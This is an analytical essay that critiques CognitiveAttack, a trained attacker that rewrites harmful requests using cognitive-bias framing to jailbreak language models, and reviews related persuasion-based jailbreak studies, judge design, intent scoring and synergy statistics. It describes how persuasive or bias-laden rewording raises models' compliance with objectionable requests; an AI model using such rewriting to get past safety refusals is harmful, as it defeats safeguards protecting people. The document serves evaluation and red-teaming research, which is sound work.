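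| Combining rewriter | A request and the whole list of biases | The names of two or more biases, a note on the combination, and the rewritten request |

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks when a refund will arrive. If the single-bias rewriter is given anchoring, it might return "My last refund took two days. When will this one arrive?" The combining rewriter might add that everyone else has already been refunded, which draws on the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow the crowd. It would also name both biases and explain the choice.

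The rewriters' output becomes training data, but it is unclear which part of the pipeline uses the detector's output. Yang and colleagues call detection the foundation of the method, yet neither of their printed algorithms includes it. They used the detector to survey existing attacks, 114 written by people and 64 generated by PAIR. It found the illusion of control, an exaggerated belief in one's influence over events, in 71.1% of the human attacks and 45.3% of PAIR's. Counting only ten of the biases, it assigned an average of 2.6 labels per human attack and 1.25 per PAIR attack.

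The team takes this as evidence that attackers already exploit cognitive biases, often without meaning to. However, it doesn't report comparing the detector's labels with people's or surveying ordinary requests. A model instructed to look for biases may find them even in a request for a recipe. The team could also easily have run the detector on the rewriters' output and counted how often its labels matched the biases the rewriters were supposed to use.

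A more basic fault is that the single-bias rewriter's instructions set the same task for every bias. They have a space for the bias's name and description, but the task always concerns false impressions of probability, in particular the idea that independent events balance out. This fits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin that has landed heads five times is due for tails. It has little to do with authority bias, which is undue trust in experts, and nothing to do with childhood amnesia, another listed bias, which is the normal inability to remember one's earliest years. The team seems to have written the instructions for one bias and reused them for the other 153. The combining rewriter's instructions contain the same task.

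A rewriter assigned authority bias therefore has two different jobs, and we can't tell from the results which one it did. When Yang and colleagues tested the biases one at a time on 50 requests, success rates against one target ranged from 2% to 44%. Every test also included the fixed wording about probability, so the ranking is weak evidence about the biases themselves. Whether the biases cause the attacks to succeed is a separate question.

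### From two rewriters to one trained attacker

According to Yang and colleagues, ordinary models wrote poor attacks when they had only instructions to go on. The team therefore trained an attacker in three stages:

1. **Examples.** DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, rewrote requests from AdvBench and from HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful instructions. Each example recorded the original request, the reasoning, the chosen biases and the rewritten request.
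2. **Imitation.** The team trained a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, to reproduce these examples.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The smaller model wrote new attacks on four targets and earned a reward for each.

The size of the training set is uncertain. The 2025 paper reports 7,000 examples with one bias and 5,000 with several, but the conference version (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,000 in total, 50.6% of them with one bias. Both versions report the same main results.

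After training, one model chooses the biases and rewrites the request in a single call. The finished system therefore has the usual attacker, target and judge, and the original division of labour remains only in the attacker's training examples.

The reward had two parts. The judge gave each reply a harm score *s* from 1, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 5, for a highly harmful one. A model also compared the original request with the rewritten one and gave an intent score *I* of −1, 0 or 1. The reward was

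$$R=0.8\left(\frac{s-3}{2}\right)+0.2\,I$$

which gives these values:

| Harm score | Very similar intent (1) | Somewhat similar (0) | Unrelated (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

An attack that completely abandons the original request but draws a reply with the top harm score receives 0.6, the same as a faithful attack whose reply scores 4. An attack that keeps only part of the request and draws a reply scoring 5 receives more than either. Because the penalty for changing the subject is so small, the method depends on the harm judge to detect when a reply no longer provides what the original request asked for.

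### Whether the rewritten request asks for the same thing

Intent preservation is the degree to which a rewritten request keeps the purpose of the original. Without it, an attack may count as successful when the target has only answered a harmless question. *CoP* (2025), which describes another attacker that combines strategies, reports that attackers sometimes drift from the original request.

CognitiveAttack measures this with a three-level intent score. The scoring model has to ignore any story around the request and rate the intentions of the original and rewritten requests as very similar, somewhat similar or unrelated. The average on HarmBench across sixteen targets was 98.2%. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they converted scores of −1, 0 and 1 into a percentage, but the simplest reading is that 98.2% of the rewritten requests scored 1.

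Three levels leave a lot of room for a rewritten question to drift from the original. For example, "On what date will my refund arrive?" might be rewritten as "My last refund took two days. How long do refunds usually take?" A scoring model could reasonably call these very similar because both are about the timing of a refund, but only the first asks for the date that the assistant must not promise. If the assistant answers the rewritten question with "usually three to five days", a lenient judge may count that as a broken rule.

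Similarly, in one of the paper's examples, the original request states a deceptive purpose, but the rewritten one omits it, and much of it reads like a request for ordinary publicity. The rewritten request may still produce something objectionable, but a target that complies with it has met only part of the original request.

Whether the judge would detect this depends on which request it is given with the reply, which Yang and colleagues don't specify. *DARWIN* (2026) also uses a five-point scale, and its top score requires the reply to fulfil the user's forbidden goal "without any deviation". The judge needs the original request to apply this standard. If it is given only the softened request, it may give the top score to a reply that fulfils that request but not the user's original goal.

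The attack success rate counts every reply with a harm score of 5, whatever its intent score. If the intent scores are accurate, this makes little difference for most targets, because only 1% or 2% of rewritten requests changed in intent. For GPT-4o the intent score was 90.0%, so up to 10 percentage points of its 49.5% success rate could come from requests whose intent had changed. A larger doubt is whether the intent scores are accurate, since the team does not report checking them against human judgments and the attacker was trained to score well on them.

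The intent scores also vary between targets, which is difficult to explain because an intent score depends only on the two requests and should not be affected by the target. On HEx-PHI, the score was 99.1% for nine of the sixteen targets and 83.6% for o3-mini. The percentages imply about 110 requests per target, and with that many, chance would rarely produce such a gap, even if the team generated new rewrites for each target. Either the attacker's rewrites or the scoring model's standards must have changed between runs.

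Some independent evidence suggests that the attacks kept their harmful intent. When Yang and colleagues added LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens for unsafe content, success rates on four targets fell from between 56% and 80% to between 3% and 5%. They say such classifiers block malicious requests. If LlamaGuard did so here, it classified nearly all the attacks that had succeeded without it as unsafe, which is unlikely if most had become harmless. But the team suspects that LlamaGuard also blocks many harmless requests, and does not report testing this.

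### Stricter ways to measure intent

*DARWIN* uses a stricter yes-or-no test. The judge compares the rewritten request with the original on the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential targets or conditions. The rewrite can use new wording or a fictional setting, but it fails if it only shares the original's topic or keeps only part of the request. The refund question about the usual wait would fail because it no longer asks for a date.

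*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) turns the comparison into a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o read each rewritten prompt and tried to pick the original request from a list of 22, and it was right 86.59% of the time. The paper describes this as a result on 20 prompts, but 20 right-or-wrong answers can only give a multiple of 5%. The figure fits 381 correct answers out of 440, which would mean 20 templates with each of the 22 requests inserted. The test is good at catching rewrites too vague to identify the original request but poor at catching softened ones, because a question about the usual wait for a refund still resembles "on what date will my refund arrive?" more than 21 questions on other subjects.

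Any automatic measure needs to be compared with human judgment. *D-Judge* (2026) made such a comparison for rewritten replies, so its figures don't transfer directly to requests. Its automatic check accepted a rewrite only if a language model found that the rewrite and the original implied each other. Requiring implication in both directions is sensible because a softened request usually follows from the original but doesn't imply it. People examined 100 rewritten replies and decided whether each gave the same amount of usable information as the original. They agreed with the check on 90.0% of the rewrites it accepted.

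A tester can also judge the reply against the original request, so the wording of the rewritten request matters less. *CoP* does this and also scores the similarity of the original and rewritten requests from 1 to 10. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is stricter, requiring an attack to evade the monitor under test and draw a reply at least as harmful as the one a separate model gave to the original request. A softened request that draws a mild reply therefore fails, provided the model that compares the replies can tell which is more harmful. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the reply is relevant to the original intent, correct and complete.

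Judging replies against the original request would have suited CognitiveAttack well. It requires no extra queries to the target, and the team could apply it to the replies they already have.

### What the training added

Yang and colleagues compared the attacker at different stages on AdvBench. The original requests almost never succeeded. The table gives the success rates of the rewritten ones:

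| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 26.3% | 12.4% | 41.5% | 16.3% | 24.1% |
| After imitation | 30.0% | 36.5% | 55.7% | 35.6% | 39.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 85.7% |

Training raised the average by about 62 points, and reinforcement learning accounted for three quarters of that gain. The 60.1% average across 30 models was therefore achieved by a trained attacker, and cannot be used to estimate what a developer would get by writing role instructions for an ordinary model.

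The attacker practised on three of these four targets during reinforcement learning. It did not practise on DeepSeek-V3, but its success rate against that model still rose by 39 points at that stage, so it learned something that carries over to other models.

The team trained on half of AdvBench and tested on the other half, but many AdvBench requests have the same meaning. When Mazeika and colleagues removed the duplicates, only 58 distinct behaviours remained. With 500 requests covering so few behaviours, most requests in the test half probably closely resemble one in the training half. HarmBench, which the team used only for testing, is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar requests. On the same four targets, the trained attacker averaged 71.5% on HarmBench, 14 points lower than on AdvBench. The team reports no HarmBench result for instructions alone, so it is unknown how much training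 helps with unfamiliar requests.

The version with instructions only appears to have rewritten each request without learning from the target's replies, whereas reinforcement learning used those replies throughout. The table therefore doesn't show that prompted roles are weak in general. PAIR and CART show that a prompted attacker can use feedback too, and a fairer experiment would let the prompted rewriter see its failures and try again. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the single-bias or the combining rewriter produced the first row, or which model filled the role. If it was DeepSeek-R1, the first two rows differ in model size as well as training.

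The instructions raised success from almost nothing to 24.1%. The improvement could come from the biases, from the fixed wording about probability, or from making the request longer and less blunt. A control that asked the same model to rewrite each request without mentioning any bias would help distinguish these explanations.

### The average over thirty models

The trained attacker's success rates on HarmBench ranged from 12.8% to 93.0% across 30 target models, all from 2025 or earlier, and exceeded 50% for 22 of them. The strongest competitor was PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. CognitiveAttack had a higher success rate than PAP on every target but one. A lead that consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from how the team measured success.

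The overlap between training and test models makes little difference to the comparison with PAP. The evaluation algorithm requires the test targets to be disjoint from the training models, but a few lines later it takes the target from the training set. All four models that the attacker practised on are among the 30 test targets. The attacker averages 70.3% on those four and 58.5% on the other 26. PAP averages 29.5% on the same 26, so leaving out the practice targets lowers both methods by about two points, and the gap between them stays at 29 points.

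The judge is a more serious concern, because the same kind of judge supplied both the training reward and the final score. Training therefore rewarded the attacker equally for drawing out more harmful replies and for drawing out replies that this judge overrates. PAP had no such training, so some of CognitiveAttack's lead may come from the judge's mistakes. The paper doesn't provide enough information to estimate how much.

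Mazeika and colleagues warned against this in 2024. HarmBench uses one classifier during attack development and another, built on a different model, for the final score. On a set of human-labelled replies, the development classifier made 51 errors and the final one made 41, and 26 of the errors were common to both. Separate judges thus offer partial protection. If an attacker exploited the development classifier's errors, about half of them would carry over to the final score.

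The trained attacker clearly got its targets to answer. Across sixteen targets, 88.0% of replies contained none of the phrases that the team treated as signs of refusal, a list so broad that it includes the word "creativity". Yang and colleagues call this share the helpfulness rate, although it measures only the absence of those phrases. The success rate on the same targets was 56.3%, so at least 32% of replies showed no sign of refusal but fell short of the top harm score. The judge evidently did not give every answer the top score. Such a gap would also be expected if many targets had answered a softened request or complied only in part.

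The headline success rate of 60.1% could be per attempt or per request. The evaluation settings allow three attempts per request, but the formula divides successful replies by all replies, which would give a rate per attempt. If 60.1% is instead the share of requests that succeeded at least once in three attempts, the rate per attempt could be anywhere from 20.0%, if each of those requests succeeded only once, to 60.1%, if each succeeded every time.

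### Where the baseline figures came from

The comparison with two older methods is also flawed, because it understates CognitiveAttack's advantage. Yang and colleagues report that CognitiveAttack beat Zou and colleagues' gradient-based suffix search by 7.7 points, 60.1% to 52.4%. But they give suffix-search results for only eight models, all open and most easy to attack. On those eight, CognitiveAttack averages 75.1%, a lead of nearly 23 points. The average for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated selection, covers only nine models, so that comparison also understates the lead.

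Many of the figures for older methods, including six of the baselines for Llama-2-7B, match to the decimal those that Mazeika and colleagues published for HarmBench. The CognitiveAttack team very probably copied them, which is a reasonable way to save computing time. But these figures don't measure the same thing as CognitiveAttack's, because HarmBench used its own classifier and scored only the model's most likely reply to each prompt, while CognitiveAttack had a different judge and three tries, with some randomness in the replies.

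The copying also seems to have introduced errors. HarmBench uses AP to abbreviate AutoPrompt, a gradient-based method, while Yang and colleagues use it for ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters. Five of their ArtPrompt figures are HarmBench's AutoPrompt figures, and these contribute 5.0 points to ArtPrompt's reported average of 16.6%. In the suffix-search column, the value for Llama-2-7B appears again in the row for the 13-billion-parameter version, and the 13-billion-parameter version's value appears in the row for the 70-billion-parameter one.

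PAP's figures don't match HarmBench's, so the team evidently ran that method itself, and the main comparison of 60.1% with 31.6% avoids these errors. However, the two methods may have been tested on different numbers of requests. PAP's rates for all 17 closed and reasoning models are multiples of 1.25%, allowing for rounding, as they would be with 80 requests, but several of CognitiveAttack's rates for the same models are not. A smaller sample would make PAP's rates less precise, but it wouldn't favour either method unless the 80 requests were unusually hard or easy.

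PAP's success rate can also depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Against Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 18.9% of the time in HarmBench and 79.0% in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same benchmark and the same family of target. HarmBench used a less capable model to write the persuasive requests, and it also used its own judge. The 60-point difference is twice the difference between CognitiveAttack and PAP.

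The paper sometimes reports two success rates for the same attack on the same target. The main table gives 71.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on HarmBench, while a table of further measurements gives 64.1%. For a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the figures are 64.9% and 69.0%. These differences are too small to erase the attack's lead over PAP, but large enough to change the ranking of targets with similar rates.

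## Whether cognitive biases explain why rewritten requests succeed

Whatever the exact rate, CognitiveAttack's rewritten requests succeed far more often than the originals. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because language models pick up human-like mental shortcuts during training, which the rewritten requests exploit. If they are right, developers could use psychologists' lists of biases to find a model's weaknesses, and making the model less biased would make it safer. Experiments show that persuasive wording can change what a model agrees to do, but there is much less evidence that biases are the reason.

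### Three things called bias

The term "cognitive bias" originally referred to a tendency in people. Psychologists detect such a bias by giving two groups the same problem with a single irrelevant difference and comparing the answers. In an anchoring experiment, both groups estimate the same quantity, but one first sees a high number and the other a low one.

Researchers now use the same method on language models, where "bias" means a tendency in a model's choices. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models pairs of business scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant detail, with *n* numbered options to choose from. The score for each pair is

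$$s=k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

where *μ<sub>C</sub>* is the average option chosen without the detail, *μ<sub>T</sub>* is the average with it, and *k* is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model moved in the same direction as people do. If a model's average rating of a used bicycle's value rose from 5.0 to 6.5 on an 11-point scale after it saw an unrelated high price, its anchoring score would be 0.15. A model's biases need not come from people, either. *CogBias* (2026) includes a family of biases that arise from the way developers train models.

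In CognitiveAttack, a bias is a label for a prompt's wording. When the rewriter labels a rewritten request "anchoring", the label describes the intended phrasing and isn't based on measuring anyone's judgment.

Social prejudice, the unfair treatment of people because of the group they belong to, is different from cognitive bias. The two are easy to confuse because CognitiveAttack's list of 154 biases includes stereotyping and in-group favouritism. Its detector found stereotyping in 11.4% of the attacks written by people, but this figure describes the attacks' wording and doesn't show that any target was prejudiced.

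### The argument and its missing step

The case for biases as the cause can be set out in four steps:

1. Models show biases like those of people.
2. Wording that invokes a bias makes a model more likely to comply.
3. The pipeline's label correctly identifies that wording.
4. Therefore the bias explains why the rewritten request succeeded.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow, because the same wording may also make a request longer, vaguer or more respectable, and any of these changes could explain why it succeeds. The second step doesn't follow from the first either. Tests of bias in models mostly concern estimates and choices between options, and refusing a request is a different kind of decision. A shop assistant that overvalues a bicycle after seeing a high price has no obvious reason to promise a refund date. The argument must also assume that the tendencies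 which distort a model's estimates weaken its refusals.

### How human the biases are

Irrelevant details can change a model's choices. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected over 2.8 million answers. The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two logically equivalent versions of a prompt, with 1,640 answers to each. The share of answers choosing one of the options was 4.3% for one version and 68.8% for the other.

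A model can be sensitive to wording and still shift in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan tested seven models for six biases, with five scenarios for each bias. Only anchoring matched the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Framing, which leads people to choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses, averaged −0.34, a reliable reversal. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it) also leaned opposite to the human direction in all seven models, though five scenarios are too few to be sure of this.

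Even for anchoring, studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces the bias. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found anchoring in simulated price negotiations and reported that models which reason before answering were less prone to it. Kraishan found no such benefit.

A model may also show a bias because it recognises the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated a study of conformity in which the real subject answers after several participants working for the experimenter have all given the same obviously wrong answer. About a third of people go along with them. When the prompt presented the task as routine, three models almost never did. When it named the experiment, two of the three still hardly ever conformed, but the other did so 83.3% of the time. That model may have been reproducing a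 result from its training text, or treating the experiment's name as an instruction.

Bose also found that anchors didn't affect this model's answers when it had learned the correct figure, but its answers followed them almost completely for invented quantities. The anchor was the only information available about those quantities, so using it isn't clearly an error. The first premise therefore has reasonable support for anchoring, and much less for the other biases on the list.

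### Persuasion and compliance

Attacks that use human persuasion on models predate CognitiveAttack. In 2024, Zeng, Lin and colleagues published *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, which introduced PAP, the persuasion method in CognitiveAttack's main comparison. PAP draws on forty persuasion techniques from social science, including appeals to evidence, authority and emotion, according to *ContextualJailbreak* (2026). Not all of these exploit a bias. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) reports that the logical appeal was the most effective, and giving someone reasons does not depend on an error of judgment.

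Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam themselves tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, among them authority, scarcity and social proof, the tendency to do what others do. A model rewrote each of 520 harmful requests in seven ways, one for each principle. The plain request got one try, whereas the persuasive version counted as a success if any of the seven rewrites worked. If a plain request succeeds at an average rate *p*, seven independent tries at each request could succeed on at most 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>7</sup> of them, which gives the last column here:

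| Target | Plain request, one try | Any of seven persuasive rewrites | Most that seven plain tries could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5.3% |

For the first three targets, repeating the plain request might have worked as well as rewriting it. The gain on the other three is too large for extra tries to explain, so something about the rewriting helped. Without a neutral rewrite for comparison, it is unclear whether that was the persuasion.

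A Wharton School group that includes Cialdini ran tests with such controls in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), using 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. The model complied with objectionable requests, such as insulting the user, about 33% of the time with control prompts and 72% of the time with prompts that used one of the seven principles.

The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before answering, using requests for help making six controlled substances. For each principle, the group wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context, then ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with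 the persuasive prompts. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. This is the best evidence for the second premise. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* takes the smaller effect as a sign that newer models are harder to sway, but the requests had also changed.

Some controls were better matched than others. The largest increase, 36 points, came from the principle of commitment, where the model first answers an easier, related request. In the group's published example, the control is the final request alone, so the two versions differ in length and context. Excluding commitment, the average increase falls from about 16 points to about 12.

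Compliance also varied widely among the seven controls, from 19% to 57%, even though they all asked the same models for the same things. That spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. If the commitment control was always the bare request, as in the published example, the bare request drew 47% compliance, more than the persuasive prompts drew for four of the seven principles. Those four did better than their own controls, but only in settings that had already lowered compliance. A tester who compared them with the bare request would have concluded that persuasion reduces compliance.

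Bias may not explain a difference in compliance even when two requests are closely matched. Knowledge at Wharton describes one pair in which changing only who was asking raised compliance from 6% to 66%. The model may have treated the asker's identity as evidence of a harmless purpose. That would be poor security, but a person could reason the same way without any bias.

Other techniques raise compliance on some models and lower it on others. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models by making a large request, waiting for the refusal and then asking for something smaller. In the original field experiment on people, this technique raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan used 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about a class of institution. Compliance rose on four models, by up to 36.5 points, fell on three,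 by up to 23.0 points, and did not clearly change on two.

Appeals to authority can also make models refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that adding a legal authority to the start of a prompt increased refusals in all three model families tested. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared different phrasings of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. An authoritative phrasing succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and a neutral one in 5, and chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in twenty. A helpful-sounding phrasing succeeded in 11, almost as often as the authoritative one.

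### What the labels pick out

Yang and colleagues tested CognitiveAttack's biases one at a time on 50 requests, and some of these biases concern memories that a language model doesn't have. The reminiscence bump, for example, is the tendency of older people to remember their youth better than other periods of life. Requests rewritten under this label succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 22% for anchoring and 8% for authority bias. Something other than the bias must have made those rewrites succeed, and it may have helped the others succeed too.

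All six of Kraishan's biases are also on the list, and both studies tested a version of the same model, so their results can be compared as a second check. If a model's own biases explained its compliance, anchoring should have had the highest success rate of the six, because it was the only one that affected the models in the same direction as people. But anchoring succeeded only as often as availability bias, the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind, for which Kraishan found no reliable effect. Escalation of commitment, which leaned the opposite way in the models, had one of the highest success rates on the whole list. The test is weak, and differences of a few points mean little with 50 requests per bias, but the results count against the causal argument.

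Counting the bias labels on successful attacks mostly measures how often the attacker uses each bias, and reveals little about the target's weaknesses. An attacker that appeals to authority in nine prompts out of ten will find that appeal in about nine successes out of ten, even if it contributes nothing. *PsychJail* (2026) points out a related error in attacks that run over several turns. Most of its successes came on the first turn, so most of the persuasion recorded in a five-turn conversation came after the attack had worked.

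### Length, context and softer requests

Of the other explanations, added length looks the least promising. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), a model rewrote factual claims persuasively while staying within 20% of their original length. The rewrites still misled automated fact-checkers, and changes in length did not predict which techniques worked. This doesn't rule out length, because checking a claim is a different task from refusing a request. The most damaging technique was obfuscation (deliberately unclear wording), which suggests that vagueness deserves more attention.

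The context given for a request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to write fallacious arguments about 80 claims, presenting the task in seven ways. When the prompt presented it as coaching, no model refused more than 0.6% of requests. Average refusal rates varied far less by claim, from 19.3% to 30.3%. A respectable setting gives a request an apparent purpose, and CognitiveAttack may label such a setting as a cognitive bias. In one of its examples, the words labelled as authority bias give the target model a professional role.

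The strongest alternative explanation is that the rewritten requests ask for something milder. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions, that a model had sometimes answered and sometimes refused, and changed each into a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if the change had made no difference. The original requests were harmless or merely controversial, and Jordan did not test rewrites that still asked for usable content, so rewording alone may account for part of the effect. Still, the change removed nearly every refusal without any attempt at persuasion. CognitiveAttack's three-level intent score could easily miss this kind of change in what a request asks for.

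Exact phrasing also matters. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased their attacks before sending them to four targets, success rates fell by 22 to 28 percentage points. More than half of the successful attacks still worked, as they should if the bias is carried by the meaning of the request. But the effects of a softened request or a respectable setting would also survive a paraphrase, so this result doesn't show that bias is the cause.

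### A control that would decide

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) treats a prompt as a goal, which is what it asks for, combined with a framing, which is how it asks. To find out whether a bias causes success, an experimenter has to keep the goal fixed and change only the part of the framing that invokes the bias. For the shop assistant that must not promise a refund date, one pair might be:

| Version | Customer's message |
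|---|---|
| Anchoring | My last refund took two days. When will this one arrive? |
| Matched control | My last refund was for shoes. When will this one arrive? |

Both messages mention an earlier refund, have the same number of words and ask the same question. Only the first includes a number that could pull the answer towards it. The same model should write both versions, and each should get the same number of tries. People who don't know which version is which should confirm that only one uses the bias and that both ask for the same thing. The judge should see the original request and the reply, but not the rewritten message that the reply answers.

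If *b* is the number of requests on which only the biased version succeeds, *c* the number on which only the control does, and *N* the total, the effect of the bias is

$$\frac{b-c}{N}$$

Suppose that out of 200 refund questions, 30 succeed only with the anchor and 12 only with the control. The anchor then raises the success rate by 9 percentage points. If the anchor made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

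In Jordan's results, asking a harmless question first lowered compliance with the next request on all nine models, by 17.8 points overall. Jordan's conclusion would have changed for five of the nine if the baseline had been those conversations instead of the direct request.

The Wharton pairs come closest to this design, while CognitiveAttack has no neutral rewrite. But even a clear difference between matched versions would show only that the biased wording matters. To connect that effect to a bias in the target, the experimenter would also have to measure anchoring in each target's ordinary estimates and check whether anchored requests work best on the targets that anchor most.

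### When a wrong label is still useful

A defender of CognitiveAttack can reply that a tester needs to find failures and doesn't need to know what causes them. The list of 154 biases pushes the rewriter to try many different phrasings, and a failure is real however the attacker found it. Kraishan similarly considers the comparison between human and machine reasoning useful for generating hypotheses, even though its main prediction failed.

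This is a good defence of the list as a search tool if bias names guide the search better than other names would. A tester could check this by giving the same rewriter 154 proverbs or professions instead, with the same number of queries, and comparing how many different failures each list uncovers.

The cause also matters when a developer tries to fix the fault. Yang and colleagues suggest using classifiers to detect bias-related language and training models further on requests that contain it. If the attacks worked because the rewritten requests asked for something milder, a model trained to distrust appeals to authority would still answer them. It might also start refusing ordinary customers who mention what their bank told them.

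## How pipelines combine strategies, and what synergy means

The rewriter that produced CognitiveAttack's training examples could put several biases into one request, and Yang and colleagues call the effect of combining them synergy. Other pipelines combine whole attack methods and make similar claims. Synergy implies that strategies achieve more together than apart. But there are several ways to calculate what they should achieve apart, and the same result can count as synergy under one calculation and interference under another.

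### What two strategies should achieve together

Synergy is a combined effect larger than a stated baseline computed from the separate effects, and interference is one smaller than that baseline. Pharmacologists have argued about the right baseline for a century, as Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif (2017) explain in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*. The baseline cannot always be the sum of the separate effects, because two drugs that each kill 60% of a culture's cells cannot together kill 120%.

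Suppose one strategy gets the shop assistant to give a refund date on 20% of requests, another on 30%, and a message that uses both on 38%.

| Baseline | Calculation | Expected rate | What 38% means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better strategy alone | The higher of 20% and 30% | 30% | Synergy of 8 points |
| Independent chances | 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 | 44% | Interference of 6 points |
| Sum | 20% + 30% | 50% | Interference of 12 points |

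*Dynamic treatment effect (DTE) curves reveal the mode of action* calls a combination of treatments synergistic if its effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, antagonistic if it does worse than the better treatment alone, and sub-additive if it falls in between. By these definitions, 38% is sub-additive.

The calculation for independent chances assumes that a request which resists one strategy is no more likely than any other to resist the second. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give a version that allows for overlap. If *p<sub>B</sub>* is the higher rate, *p<sub>A</sub>* the lower one and *r* the correlation between them, the expected rate is

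$$p_{AB}=p_B+p_A(1-p_B)(1-r)$$

With *r* = 1, the stronger strategy succeeds on every request where the weaker one does, and the formula gives 30%. With *r* = 0 it gives 44%. A correlation of about 0.43 gives 38%, so correlation alone can explain the result in the example, without synergy or interference. Some correlation is likely in practice, since some requests are easier than others whatever the strategy.

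Combining a strategy with itself should not change its success rate, but the independence formula also gives the wrong figure here, predicting 51% for a strategy that succeeds on 30% of requests. Roell and colleagues report that critics have long raised this objection, which pharmacologists call the sham mixture. It matters for red teaming because two strategies with different names may be nearly the same, and will then appear to interfere with each other. The main alternative in pharmacology compares the doses that produce equal effects, but a prompt strategy has no obvious dose.

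### Two attempts or one merged attempt

The 44% is the share of requests on which at least one of two separate messages would work if their chances of success were independent. A merged message is a different test because the assistant sees both strategies at once and replies once. Two separate messages together succeed on at least as many requests as the better one alone, but merging the strategies can stop both from working. For example, a friendly message and an angry complaint might each get the assistant to give a refund date, but a message that is both friendly and angry may only confuse it.

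Cancer researchers have to make the same distinction. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, argue that many drug combinations beat single drugs because each patient has two chances of getting a drug that works, without the drugs interacting. In one of their examples, with 41 human stomach tumours grown in mice, one drug held the disease back for at least three months in 27% of the tumours, and another did so in 17%. Counting the better result for each tumour raises the share to 41%. This calculation needs no assumption about how responses to the two drugs are correlated, because each tumour was tested with both drugs separately.

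A red-team tester can do this more easily than a cancer researcher, by sending both messages to the target for every request and measuring how often at least one works. If that happens on 44% of requests, a tester with two queries per request does better to send the messages separately than to send the merged message once. With only one query, the merged message is the better choice, at 38% against 30%. A fair comparison gives both approaches the same number of queries, because the merged message may also do better with a second try.

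*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens unequal tests to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not help, because the two rates estimate different things. The same problem arises when designers compare a pipeline that tries several mixtures of strategies on each request with a single strategy tried once.

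### Strong pairs that arise by chance

CognitiveAttack's list of 154 biases allows 154 × 153 ÷ 2 = 11,781 pairs. Suppose a tester tries every pair on 50 requests, and every pair has the same true success rate of 25%. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{50}}\approx0.061$$

or about 6 percentage points. Most pairs will score between 19% and 31%. But with so many pairs, about 160 should reach 40% or more by luck, and if their results vary independently, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one reaches 50%. The tester could then announce a pair that works twice as well as the average, when all the pairs are equally good.

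This kind of selection also creates false synergy. The tester picks the winning pair for its high combined score, so luck has probably raised that score but has not raised the baseline in the same way, because the tester did not pick the two single strategies for their scores.

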